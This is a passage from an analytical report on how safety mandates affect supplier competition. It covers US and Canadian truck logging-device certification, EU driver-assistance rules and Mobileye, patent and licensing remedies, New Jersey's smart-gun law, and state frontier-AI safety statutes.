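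Neither system stops a carrier from misusing a device that works properly. After a truck hit a bus in 2022, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, found that the truck's carrier, Triton Logistics, had invented co-drivers. When a driver ran out of hours, he called the office, which signed him out and signed in a co-driver who was not there. Transport Canada acknowledges that a driver who borrows another's login can do much the same in Canada. A laboratory can check whether a device keeps a permanent record of every edit, but it cannot predict whether the vendor's staff will later erase hours for customers. The NTSB recommended requiring vendors to keep an audit log of logins and account changes, which investigators could use after a device is on the road.

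### The 2025 overhaul and its aftermath

Reports of how many devices FMCSA removed in 2025 range from 25 to 62. On December 1, Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* gave 25 for the year so far. The monthly figures in Truckers News' *5 more ELDs removed from FMCSA's list of registered devices* (2025) add up to a similar total, 23 by late November. Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) counted 62 new entries on the list of revoked devices, but that count may include separate versions of one product or devices that vendors withdrew themselves.

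The US Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* credits the department's "enhanced vetting" with removing 42 devices, but that figure appears to include older cases. FMCSA removed 25 devices by December 1, three more a week later, at least three at the end of the month and nine in February 2026, for a total of at least 40. Most of these removals came before the new vetting could have had any effect.

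The vetting started with an announcement on December 1, 2025. FMCSA staff now check a vendor's contact details, specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with devices that are listed, revoked or under review. They then approve the application, ask for more information, examine it further or deny it. The vetting was meant to stop vendors from returning after they lost their listing. Zach Meiborg, a carrier owner quoted in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025), said these vendors would "copy and paste their code" and start a new company the following week.

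Vendors still certify their own devices, and FMCSA still does not test them. The screening covers new applications, so it could do little about dishonest vendors already on the list. FMCSA had to find those one at a time, and it removed at least 36 devices in four batches between February and August 2026 before the 133 in November. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the administrator, Derek Barrs, sat in a parked truck while a driver showed him how a provider could reset the driver's log. In October, Barrs said the agency was considering further changes to how it oversees the devices.

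The ATA and the CVSA want third-party certification. A few days after the November removals, the ATA published a plan for independent testing and closer oversight of vendors (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). OOIDA has also called for a "comprehensive ELD certification process", because its members pay for devices that do not work. The main American support for a gatekeeper therefore comes from the vendors' customers, whereas Stigler expected an industry to seek control over entry for its own protection. Honest carriers also want to stop rivals from undercutting them with illegal hours.

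### What happens when a device loses its listing

A carrier must stop using a revoked device at once and go back to paper logs or logging software. It normally has 60 days to install a registered replacement. After that, inspectors treat a truck without one as having no log and can order it off the road.

Replacing the device means buying new hardware, fitting it in every truck, retraining drivers and moving old records. Contracts can also make switching harder. Justin Sanders, a safety consultant, told Bulk Transporter that carriers had become locked into three-year contracts with vendors that did not do what they had promised. After a revocation, the carrier has to change vendor but does not automatically get back what it has paid.

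FMCSA can also reverse a revocation. At the end of December 2025 it revoked Forward Thinking Systems' Field Warrior device and told carriers to replace it before March 1. Heavy Duty Trucking reported on February 26 that the device was back on the list, so carriers that had already replaced it had bought devices they did not need.

Changing vendors by choice is harder than one would expect for such a simple device. The rule standardizes the log file that goes to inspectors, but not anything else a fleet keeps with its vendor. By 2019 vendors were adding cameras, driver coaching and data analysis to the basic log. J. J. Keller offered to monitor data from a rival's system, but only if the rival and the fleet both signed a data-sharing agreement. The Trimble manager said vendors would probably never again encounter a fleet that had no system.

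The timetable also helped vendors keep their customers. Close to half of the 3 million units in service in early 2019 were older recorders that carriers had to upgrade to full ELDs or replace by December. Omnitracs could upgrade its customers' devices with an over-the-air software update, and KeepTruckin let customers make the change on a screen. A carrier could therefore upgrade in seconds if it stayed with its vendor, but needed new hardware to switch.

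### Whether the logs made roads safer

FMCSA expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The ATA says that violations of the hours rules have fallen by more than half since the mandate began. But inspectors find violations by reading logs, so a log that a vendor has falsified counts as compliance. An unknown share of the decline may therefore come from better cheating.

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used data from 4 million roadside inspections and every federally recorded crash from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small carriers, most of which had put off buying electronic logging devices, with eight large carriers that had installed them years before. Anything that affected all carriers alike, such as the weather, should cancel out.

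After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Scott and colleagues call this shift offense displacement. Drivers who could no longer stretch their hours seem to have driven faster to cover the same miles, and the log does not penalize speeding. Crashes rose by 11.6% among single-truck carriers and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The University of Arkansas, where Balthrop worked, said more cautiously that crashes did not fall and may have risen.

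The comparison depends on eight large fleets, which may have reacted differently to the busy freight market of 2018 for reasons unrelated to the logs. Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, got the opposite result on speeding. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began in April 2018 with the eight months after and found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry, according to CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*. He had no control group and did not dispute the findings on crashes. Both results could be true if large fleets improved while small carriers got worse.

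Reducing fatigue could prevent only a limited share of fatal truck crashes. Opponents cited FMCSA's own database, which listed fatigue as a factor in only 1.4% to 1.8% of them between 2011 and 2014. The true share is probably higher, because fatigue is hard to prove after a crash. Still, the best available study found no sign of the promised reduction in crashes, at least in the mandate's first nine months.

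Fleets that inspectors cited for tampering have a crash rate 56% higher than others, according to a forthcoming CVSA report described in FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026). This suggests that unreliable devices are most common among the fleets most likely to crash. Tampering may not have caused the extra crashes, since a carrier willing to falsify logs may also neglect its brakes.

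### Open entry or reliable devices

The American system gave carriers a wide choice as soon as the mandate began, but years later many had to throw away their devices. Canadian carriers waited about a year and a half for a reasonable selection, but Canada has removed few devices since. The Canadian delay happened once, whereas American carriers have faced new revocations almost every month or two. On this record, outside testing is the better choice for a device like this one, provided the main brands are willing to be tested. The case for testing would be weaker if the test cost so much that only two or three vendors took it.

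A late switch to independent testing would be difficult for the United States. Between March and November 2022, as enforcement approached, Canada's list of approved devices grew by 33, or about four a month. At that pace, testing 700 devices would take about 14 years. Many American vendors would never apply, and the larger market would attract more laboratories, but a short deadline could still leave carriers competing for a few approved products. The regulator could avoid much of this by accrediting several laboratories before it sets the deadline, and by letting devices already in trucks stay in use while they wait for a test. A shortage of accredited evaluators could delay AI models in the same way.

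Devices tested before sale would also need checks afterwards, because the worst American frauds happened in vendors' offices after the trucks were on the road. By 2023 Canada had begun to sample devices in use, partly to catch changes made through software updates. These checks cost a new vendor little until it has customers, so they keep out fewer competitors than a harder test before sale would.

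## EU driver assistance: can a technology-neutral rule favour one supplier?

The European Union (EU), like Canada with its logging devices, requires an outside laboratory to test a new car's safety systems before the car goes on sale. Since 2022 those systems have included software that works out the speed limit, brakes for obstacles and checks whether the driver is alert. Carmakers can choose the technology and the supplier, and many choose Mobileye, an Israeli company that designs chips and software for cameras behind the windshield. It works with more than 50 carmakers, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to American regulators. A rule that names no technology could still help such a company, because a carmaker that already uses its chip can often add a newly required function in software.

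### What became compulsory and when

*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the General Safety Regulation, sets the requirements and gives each system two deadlines. After the first, authorities refuse to approve a new model without the system. After the second, nobody may register a new vehicle without it, even if the model has been on sale for years.

| System in cars and vans | New models | All new vehicles |
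|---|---|---|
| Intelligent speed assistance | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Drowsiness and attention warning | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Emergency braking for vehicles and obstacles | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Emergency lane keeping | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| Distraction warning | July 2024 | July 2026 |

Vehicles with hydraulic power steering had two more years to meet the lane-keeping requirement. The drowsiness system monitors how the vehicle behaves for signs of tiredness, while the distraction warning usually needs a camera aimed at the driver's face. Drivers can switch off speed assistance, emergency braking and lane keeping, but all three turn back on the next time the car is started.

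### How the speed-limit test works

Intelligent speed assistance shows the current speed limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets its technical requirements. Carmakers can use a flashing symbol followed by a sound, a signal through the accelerator pedal, or a function that slows the car unless the driver overrides it. A driver slightly over the limit hears the sound after six seconds, and one who is 30% over hears it after three.

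The harder part is finding out the speed limit. In the first test, the laboratory chooses at least three numeric signs, both printed and electronic, and puts them where the car's stored map shows none. The car must display the right number within two seconds of passing each sign. The Commission wanted systems to catch temporary limits at roadworks, so a car that relied only on a stored map would fail. A camera is the obvious solution, but the Commission would also accept a car that learned of the signs from other vehicles in real time.

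The second test uses signs that imply a speed limit without stating it, such as the sign at the start of a motorway. The software has to apply the right limit for each country, which for cars on a motorway is 120 km/h in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria.

The third test is a drive of 400 km on public roads. Towns, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in the dark. The score is

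TP_D = (d_correct ÷ d_total) × 100%

where d_correct is the distance over which the system had the right limit and d_total is the distance that counts. A system needs 90% overall and 80% on each type of road. Suppose the route has 100 km in towns and 150 km on each of the other two types. A system that is right for 80 km in towns and 140 km on each of the others scores exactly 90% and passes, though it had the wrong limit for one kilometer in five in towns.

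Besides passing these tests, the carmaker must document that the system will work throughout the EU by identifying difficult situations in different countries and showing how the system handles them. Belgium's regions, for example, set different speed limits for the road out of a town. The Commission publishes a catalogue of every country's signs and the response it expects to each, so a newcomer at least knows what its software must recognize.

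The Commission wrote in the preamble that the requirements should be "technology neutral and performance-based" as far as possible. It also called the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps the state of the art, and one scoring rule slightly favors that combination. The laboratory ignores stretches of road where the sign is missing, hidden or ambiguous, but a carmaker may ask it to count those where the system got the limit right anyway. A car with a good map will get the limit right on those stretches more often than one with only a camera. So if the rules favored any technology, it was not the one Mobileye went on to promote.

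### A camera-only system

In August 2022, Mobileye (2022) called the requirements "difficult to meet" but said its customers' cars could pass with cameras alone. It also offered its own maps, built from data that cars with its equipment send back, as a second source for when a camera cannot see a sign.

The following July, Mobileye (2023) announced the first camera-only system to win approval. Six laboratories in five European countries had tested it, and carmakers could use it in all 27 EU countries plus Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The software identifies which lane a sign applies to and reads the text on town-entrance signs. Where there is no sign, it infers the type of road from the scene. Mobileye can also send the "signature" of a new sign design to cars already on the road.

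The company said that its system performed better than ones that combine cameras with low-resolution maps, and that it usually cost less, but it published no figures for either comparison. The announcement does show that carmakers had another way to comply. By then, new models had needed speed assistance for a year, and rival systems met the standard with cameras and maps. Carmakers were in a better position than table-saw makers would have been, because only one of the three working methods for saws was on sale in an ordinary saw.

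Mobileye's main advantage was that carmakers whose vehicles already had its EyeQ4 or EyeQ6 chips could comply with a software update, without new hardware. A carmaker using another company's chip would have had to redesign its equipment to get the same system, so the offer was worth most to Mobileye's existing customers.

Mobileye presents regulation to carmakers in the same way. Its *ADAS Regulations overview* (2026), a guide to rules on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), says more manufacturers are choosing platforms that combine the required functions, "rather than treating each mandate as a separate integration problem", and recommends Mobileye's own combined product. The first growth strategy in the company's annual report is to benefit from changes in regulation and safety ratings. The company also leads an industry group working on standards for automated driving, where it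 promotes its own safety model, and it values the government-affairs experience of Intel, its majority owner. Mobileye has an obvious interest in the next rule, though none of this shows that it shaped the one on speed assistance.

### What Mobileye's sales show

Mobileye's revenue fell from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $1.7 billion in 2024, the year speed assistance became compulsory in every new EU car, then recovered to $1.9 billion in 2025. The fall probably had little to do with the mandate. According to Reuters, Mobileye's customers had stocked up on chips during the pandemic to avoid a shortage and were using up those chips. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because some of it must reflect carmakers returning to normal orders.

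Mobileye shipped 35.7 million systems in 2025, up 23% from 29.0 million in 2024, but its revenue rose by only 15%. Revenue per system fell by about 7%, to roughly $53. This is an imperfect measure of price, because the total mixes ordinary chips with a few much more expensive systems. Still, a vendor with captive customers should be able to charge more, and there is no sign of that here. Mobileye also reported a net loss in each of the three years, although much of the total loss came from accounting charges, such as a $2.7 billion write-down in 2024.

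Mobileye's revenue from China hardly changed in 2025, rising from $424 million to $428 million, so the growth came from elsewhere. Much of it may have come from Europe. But the company records revenue by the country it ships to, and it ships mostly to parts makers, whose factories may be far from where the cars are sold.

The third deadline did not produce a visible surge either. Mobileye's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, just before the July deadline, was $508 million, about the same as a year earlier, and the company expected growth of 4% to 7% for the full year (Mobileye, 2026).

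Most of Mobileye's success came before the mandate. Intel paid $15.3 billion for the company in 2017, two years before the EU adopted the regulation. By July 2023, a year before speed assistance became compulsory in all new cars, manufacturers had built more than 140 million vehicles with Mobileye technology.

Safety ratings explain part of this. Euro NCAP, a European program that tests cars and publishes the results, rewards carmakers for equipment the law does not require. Similar programs in Australia, Japan and Korea have adopted its policies. Mobileye says both ratings and regulation have driven the spread of basic driver assistance since 2014. Their effects are hard to separate by date because Euro NCAP's latest changes took effect in 2026, the same year as the last EU deadline.

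Carmakers have also added some of the technology voluntarily. In 2016, manufacturers in the United States committed to making automatic emergency braking standard, years before American regulators required it. Emergency braking would probably have become common in Europe without a mandate too. Speed assistance is different, because few people would pay extra for an alarm that sounds when they speed. If the mandate strengthened any supplier's position, the effect should be clearest for speed assistance.

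Testing whether the EU rule favoured one supplier would require each supplier's share of speed-assistance systems in new European cars before and after each deadline, along with prices. The comparison would have to include Bosch and the specialists in driver monitoring. Mobileye's accounts cover the whole world and combine all its functions, so they can neither show nor rule out that the mandate entrenched the company.

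Any such count would have to identify the chip as well as the brand on the camera unit. Mobileye sells mainly through large parts makers, including Aptiv, Magna, Valeo and ZF. A carmaker could switch from one of these firms to another and still depend on Mobileye, much as a trucking company can replace its logging device with one that runs the same software.

### Why carmakers might stay with one supplier

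Even without evidence of entrenchment in the sales figures, a carmaker would have several reasons not to change supplier once it had chosen one.

The first is the cost of testing a new system in its own vehicles. Mobileye says that developing driver assistance takes large sets of test data and long validation with each carmaker before production. It has designed its more advanced products to share a main circuit board, so a customer that has validated one has less work when it upgrades to the next. A customer that moves to a competitor loses that saving.

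The second reason is that several required functions run on one chip. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, told investors after the 2025 results that carmakers need to put the technology on a single control unit to keep costs low. He is probably right about the cost, but combining functions also makes it harder for a rival to sell just one of them.

Suppose a carmaker pays $50 for a chip that handles braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. A rival offers a separate speed-assistance unit for $12. The carmaker still needs the chip for the other two functions, so dropping speed assistance from it might save only $3. The rival would have to cut its price below $3 to win the order, even if its unit were four times as good at reading signs.

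The rival could offer to replace the whole chip instead. If revalidating all three functions cost $20 million, that would add $40 to each of the 500,000 cars, and the rival would have to charge less than $10 for a system that now costs $50. A manufacturer that used the same system in 5 million cars would pay only $4 a car for validation, so it could switch for a modest discount. Bundling therefore weakens the bargaining position of small carmakers more than that of large ones.

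The July 2026 deadline makes bundling a particular concern for driver-monitoring specialists. Every new car now needs a distraction warning, which should have given them an excellent market. But Mobileye sells driver monitoring combined with its outward-facing cameras, and says this is better than a standalone system. That may be true, since a warning could take account of what is happening on the road. It also means specialists must compete with a function that carmakers can add to equipment they are already buying.

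Approval rules also affect switching suppliers. The Commission defines a type of speed-assistance system by its hardware and overall software architecture, so a new chip would probably need a new approval. But a supplier can get a speed-assistance system approved as a separate unit, and a carmaker that fits an approved unit does not have to repeat the sign tests or the 400 km drive. A new supplier can therefore spread the cost of one approval over all its customers. The EU offers the same option for reversing detection and event data recorders, but not for drowsiness warnings, distraction warnings or emergency braking in cars. Suppliers of those systems have to go through approval again with every type of vehicle.

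A carmaker must also keep a car's speed-limit detection up to standard for 14 years after building the car, so one built in 2026 must still comply in 2040. If the system uses a map, the carmaker must provide free updates at least once a year for the first seven years. These duties make sense because signs and speed limits change, but they give carmakers a good reason to avoid a small supplier that might not exist in 2040, however good its product is now.

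A large store of data also helps an established supplier. Mobileye said in 2023 that it had 400 petabytes of driving footage, which its engineers can search for examples of rare signs. It estimates that more than 8 million vehicles send it information for its maps, and calls this a network effect because each additional car improves the product for the rest. The Commission's public catalogue lists the signs a newcomer should look for, but the newcomer must still find footage of them taken in the dark and at awkward angles.

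The Commission made entry harder by publishing its technical rules late. The General Safety Regulation required it to publish them at least 15 months before the first deadline for each system. The speed-assistance rules appeared on November 17, 2021, less than eight months before the deadline for new models, and the distraction-warning rules appeared in November 2023 for a July 2024 deadline. Suppliers had some earlier warning on speed assistance because the Commission had adopted the text in June 2021, but Mobileye needed more than two years to develop and certify its camera-only system. A company starting from nothing when the speed-assistance rules were published could not have been ready for the first deadline, though it had nearly 32 months before the second, when the mandate reached all new cars.

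These obstacles do not protect Mobileye from every competitor. The company warns its shareholders about growing competition from new chip manufacturers and from carmakers, which have enough money to pay for validation and enough cars or customers to spread the cost.

### Accuracy and annoyance

A system that barely passes the road test can show the wrong speed limit for 10% of the distance counted. For someone who drives 12,000 km a year on similar roads, that could mean up to 1,200 km a year with the wrong limit. If the displayed limit is too low, the driver gets warnings while driving legally, and if it is too high, the driver gets no warning when speeding.

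The Commission wrote that "sub-optimal systems" could distract or overload drivers with false warnings, and it limited each sound to five seconds to reduce annoyance. It described speed assistance as a best-effort aid that leaves the driver responsible for obeying the law. In its announcements, Mobileye repeats an estimate, which it attributes to the EU, that speed assistance could reduce collisions by up to 30% and deaths by up to 20%. These figures are forecasts of the most the technology might achieve, and the benefit will be smaller if many drivers turn the system off at the start of each trip.

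The test gives suppliers little reason to do much better than 90%. A carmaker that only wants to comply can buy the cheapest system that passes, and car buyers are unlikely to know which company's software is reading the signs. Carmakers bought Takata's inflators in similar conditions, although a wrong speed limit is much less dangerous than an exploding inflator. But bad speed assistance is easy to notice, and drivers will blame the carmaker, which can press its supplier to improve if it has a realistic alternative.

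Better evidence should come from carmakers, which must report how much of the time drivers leave speed assistance on and how often they override it. National authorities had to send the first combined figures to the Commission in July 2024 and then update them at least every six months for two years. By July 7, 2027, the Commission must publish an evaluation of the regulation that includes the accuracy and error rate of speed assistance in real driving, how widely carmakers have fitted the systems and how convenient drivers find them. The regulation does not require the Commission to report who supplies the systems or what carmakers pay for them.

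## Legal tools that limit a vendor's power under a mandate

Under world trade law, governments are already expected to write rules that leave the method open, as the EU did when it let carmakers choose how a car works out the speed limit. American federal policy also favours such rules. If a vendor gains control anyway, governments can use other tools, including court-ordered patent licences and lawsuits for misleading a regulator. Some of these tools have existed for decades, long enough to check whether they have worked as intended.

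### The preference for performance standards

Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* obliges members to base technical regulations on performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". A technical regulation is a compulsory rule about a product or how producers make it, so the article covers safety mandates for saws and cars. Other agreements cover services, government purchasing, and measures on food safety and pests.

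The phrase "wherever appropriate" in Article 2.8 lets a government argue that only a particular device will do. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a company that disagrees has to persuade its own government to complain. A foreign vendor may succeed if a design standard keeps out its products, but a domestic rival of the favored vendor has little chance, since its own government wrote the rule.

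Members must also give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's technical regulations as equivalent to their own, though they don't have to accept them. Acceptance could bring in many suppliers at once, for instance if one country let truckers use logging devices that met a neighbor's rules.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) applies the same preference to federal agencies, "where feasible and appropriate". Many standards mix required results with prescribed methods, and in those cases agencies should choose the standard that allows the most flexibility. OMB also asks agencies to consider whether small and medium-sized firms can comply.

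The circular applies to executive agencies, but not to Congress, which was free to name airbags in its 1991 act. It doesn't apply to the states either, and California wrote the gasoline standard that Unocal's patents covered. Independent commissions are exempt to the extent that a statute gives them separate rules on using private standards, so the CPSC is probably partly exempt. The circular also creates no right to sue, so a manufacturer cannot challenge a rule in court just because the agency ignored OMB's preference.

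The main check on agencies is a yearly report. An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable consensus standard exists must explain why to NIST, which passes the explanation to OMB. This requirement doesn't distinguish design standards from performance standards, so an agency that adopts a consensus standard full of prescribed methods doesn't have to explain that choice.

Regulators often follow the preference for performance standards, as the CPSC did with table saws, but a vendor like SawStop may hold patents on every practical way to pass the test.

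### A compulsory licence that nobody has used

Congress created a more direct remedy when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1970. Section 308, which stands in the United States Code's *Mandatory licensing* (2018), allows a court to make a patent owner license a company that needs the patent to meet a federal pollution standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first applies to the Attorney General, who must determine that:

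1. the company needs the patent to comply with federal standards for new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants or new motor vehicles;
2. the patent is in public or commercial use, or its owner intends it to be, and the company cannot reasonably obtain the technology otherwise;
3. no reasonable alternative way of complying exists; and
4. without the licence, competition may decline substantially or a monopoly may develop.

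The Attorney General may then certify the case to a federal district court, and the court may order a licence on reasonable terms. The EPA, the Attorney General and the court can each decline to act even if the company meets every condition.

The EPA's procedure, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994), also requires a company to have made reasonable efforts to get a licence on similar terms before it applies, and each application can cover only one patent. A similar law for table saws would have been hard to use against SawStop, which had more than 100 patents, because a rival might have needed several applications, each with its own proof that no reasonable alternative existed.

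The licence can cover only what the company needs to comply, and it must allow for termination when that need ends. The owner receives "adequate remuneration" that takes account of the licence's economic value. This could undo much of the benefit, because under a mandate the licence is worth as much to the company as staying in business. The vendor in the worked example makes $150 on each device before the law passes and $400 afterwards. If a court valued the licence as of the later date, it could award the vendor most of the gain from the mandate.

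That danger is still theoretical. A 1993 comment in the Tulane Environmental Law Journal, *Compulsory Patent Licenses and Environmental Protection*, reported that the EPA had never used section 308. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report, *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions*, could not find "even a single instance" in which anyone had invoked it. The report also found no use of similar provisions for atomic energy and plant varieties.

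The best available evidence on whether section 308 encourages voluntary licensing is a 1982 survey by the American Bar Association's patent section, which the Tulane comment describes. The survey found that the provision was not a factor in licensing, contrary to some commentators' view that the threat of an order is enough to make patent owners grant licences voluntarily. Among companies that knew of section 308, 16.13% had considered it when deciding whether to invest in a pollution-control idea. The survey may have been small, since 16.13% matches five companies out of 31, and by 1982 the industry had seen twelve years without a single order.

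The EPA has also avoided the issue by demanding less. In 1992, when it was deciding how to limit dry cleaners' emissions of perchloroethylene, a toxic solvent, it concluded that a patent on one possible control device made such controls "unachievable" for some existing machines. The Tulane comment objects that the agency should ignore patents, because section 308 lets it make any technology available. That overstates the agency's power, since the Attorney General and a court must also agree. The objection still has merit, because a regulator that avoids patented devices prevents vendors from gaining power over buyers but gives the public weaker protection.

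Agencies have been just as reluctant to use a better-known power. The Bayh-Dole Act allows them to license inventions made with federal money to other firms if the patent owner has not met certain public needs. *Public Patent Powers*, a Michigan Law Review article that found 113 federal powers over patents in 68 laws, reports that no agency has used this one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) received several petitions about high drug prices and rejected them because the drugs were on the market. By that reasoning, the power would help if a sole vendor refused to supply the device, but not if it sold to everybody at the high price of $500.

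Courts can reach a similar result by refusing to order an infringer to stop. Until 2006 they almost always issued such an order, called an injunction, against a company found to have infringed a patent. In *eBay v. MercExchange* the Supreme Court required them to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest before issuing one. If a court refuses the injunction, the infringer can keep selling and pay damages.

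Courts' power to refuse injunctions would probably have helped SawStop's rivals little. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts still grant most injunctions and refuse them mainly when the patent owner doesn't sell the invention itself, as SawStop did. The public interest has occasionally decided a case. In 1934, a federal appeals court would not shut down a Milwaukee sewage plant that infringed a patent, because raw sewage would have gone into Lake Michigan. An injunction against SawStop's rivals, by contrast, would still have left buyers with SawStop's own products. The International Trade Commission has some discretion to admit infringing imports when competition is at stake, but it banned the Bosch saw.

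### Unocal and the undisclosed patents

A regulator can write around a patent or bargain over it only if it knows the patent exists. The FTC charged Unocal with misrepresentation over California's work on its gasoline standard, which began in the late 1980s and in which the company took an active part. According to the law firm Tycko & Zavareei, whose website describes a class action by drivers, the central allegation is that Unocal misled the regulator and industry groups into adopting standards that overlapped with patents it had not disclosed.

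The FTC estimated that enforcing the patents could cost consumers more than $500 million a year. At about five cents a gallon, that implies sales of roughly ten billion gallons in the warmer months, probably close to the whole California market.

An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's complaint, but in July 2004 the commissioners unanimously reversed the dismissal and sent the case back for a full hearing. The parties settled in the summer of 2005, before they had finished their closing briefs. The orders in the FTC's *In the Matter of Chevron Corporation and Unocal Corporation* ended enforcement of the patents, stopped the companies from collecting royalties, and made them drop their pending suits. Unocal admitted no violation. The drivers' class action ended in a separate $48 million settlement, less than a tenth of one year's potential cost, although the suit concerned only what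 drivers had already paid.

The outcome was close to a complete victory for consumers, but it is weak evidence that the law deters other companies. No court decided whether Unocal had broken the law. Chevron was waiting for approval to buy Unocal for about $18 billion, so it had an unusually strong reason to give up royalties that might have brought in $500 million a year. A patent owner with no merger at stake might have kept fighting. Even with the merger, the remedy came about fifteen years after the regulator started work.

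The FTC's theory also depended on deception. SawStop's patents were public when its founders petitioned for a rule, and the company later publicly offered to give one up. A duty to disclose patents would therefore have given the CPSC no new information. Disclosure helps most while a regulator can still choose another technology, which California might have done in the early 1990s.

### What a licensing promise settles

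Private standards bodies try to deal with patents before anyone depends on the patented technology. The Office of Management and Budget wants these bodies to have clear rules on disclosing patents and on promising to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Such a promise mainly prevents a patent holder from refusing to license at all. If SawStop had made one, a manufacturer in Grizzly's position could have gone to court over the price of a licence, but SawStop was free to refuse.

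The promise should also bind later owners of the patents. The pledge by SawStop's founder meant little once he sold the company. Under the policies OMB describes, the obligation would have passed to the buyer along with the patents.

These promises are hard to apply to performance standards. OMB's requirement applies to a standard that "includes patented technology". A rule that limits the cut in a test probe to 3.5 mm includes no technology, even if one company's patents cover every saw that can pass. A standards body could therefore adopt the test without asking anyone for a licence, and manufacturers would learn only later that they need one. The two remedies that OMB recommends could undermine each other unless the policy covers any patent that manufacturers need in order to comply.

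Disputes over the rate persist because a "reasonable" royalty could be calculated on the whole product or only on the added parts. At the 8% royalty that the CPSC expected, SawStop would collect $160 on a $2,000 cabinet saw if the rate applied to the whole saw, but only about $5 or $6 if it applied to the added parts.

The patent owner and the buyer can also disagree about the date for valuing the patent, because a patent is worth more once everyone must meet the standard. American courts usually ask what rate a willing owner and a willing buyer would have agreed to when the infringement began. Under a mandate, infringement typically begins after the law has passed, when the buyer would agree mainly because it must comply. An agency that wants a rate based on the invention's own merits would need to specify an earlier date or get the owner to commit to a rate before the rule becomes final.

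Some parties also benefit from delay. A manufacturer that is allowed to keep selling while a court sets the royalty can put off paying, and a patent owner may hope that a smaller company will run out of money for lawyers. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how well promises of fair terms work, because companies that agree on a rate don't go to court. But a small firm that needs certainty before it redesigns a product benefits less from such a promise than from a published price.

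### A trigger that frightened off the first seller

Lawmakers can require a device that is not yet on the market by using a trigger clause, which starts the mandate when some event occurs. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law on smart guns, handguns that only an authorized user can fire. Once such a gun was on sale anywhere in the country, dealers in New Jersey would eventually have to stop selling all other handguns.

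The law promised the first manufacturer a market without ordinary competitors, so by the reasoning of the worked example, companies should have raced to be first. Seventeen years later, in 2019, the local radio station New Jersey 101.5 reported that American stores still had no smart guns. Gun-rights supporters had opposed any sale that would start the ban, and manufacturers faced threats of a boycott. New Jersey has about 3% of the American population, so a company that sold the first smart gun would have gained a captive market there but risked its sales everywhere else.

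FOX 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available* reported that supporters of the 2019 replacement blamed the old law for holding up sales across the country. They had fought for smart guns, so their admission carries some weight. But the law may not have been the only obstacle, because buyers may also have doubted that an electronic lock would work in an emergency.

The trigger was badly chosen because it depended on the arrival of the first seller, when the market would have only one. Waiting for a second independent supplier would avoid that, and no single company would be blamed for starting the mandate. But it would also give opponents a way to prevent the rule from ever taking effect. If a table-saw mandate had depended on a second supplier, the big saw makers would have had another reason to keep their joint design off the market.

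New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) repealed the ban on ordinary handguns. A state commission now sets performance standards for smart guns and keeps a roster of approved models. According to Giffords, a gun-control organization, once the first model is listed, dealers must offer smart guns for sale but can keep selling other handguns. A smart-gun manufacturer therefore gets a place in shops, but its entry into the market no longer bans other handguns. This makes the safety rule weaker, since buyers can still choose a gun that anyone can fire.

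*Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*, from the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, lists the commission's criteria, which include reliable personalization technology and features that prevent accidental discharge. These criteria leave the method fairly open, but the statute defines a personalized handgun more narrowly, as one with a permanent, programmable feature that the manufacturer builds in and nobody can deactivate. A company that makes a lock for handguns people already own therefore apparently cannot get onto the roster, however well its lock works.

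## What AI safety rules make developers buy, and who sells it

The three American states that regulate frontier AI mostly require developers to write their own safety plans and report on how they follow them, which a company can do with its own staff. None of the three keeps a list of approved models like New Jersey's roster of smart guns. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, and European rules create some demand for outside testing. Rules on labelling AI content and proposals to track AI chips would create business for very different suppliers.

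### What the rules require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has covered developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

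California's SB 53 requires a company's plan to describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess risks, and each report to state how far outside evaluators took part. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require a company to hire any. An earlier version required yearly independent audits, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the legislature dropped them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could publish a plan to do essentially nothing.

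New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same wording on third parties as California's law. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore add requirements without a new statute, though a compulsory audit might exceed its powers.

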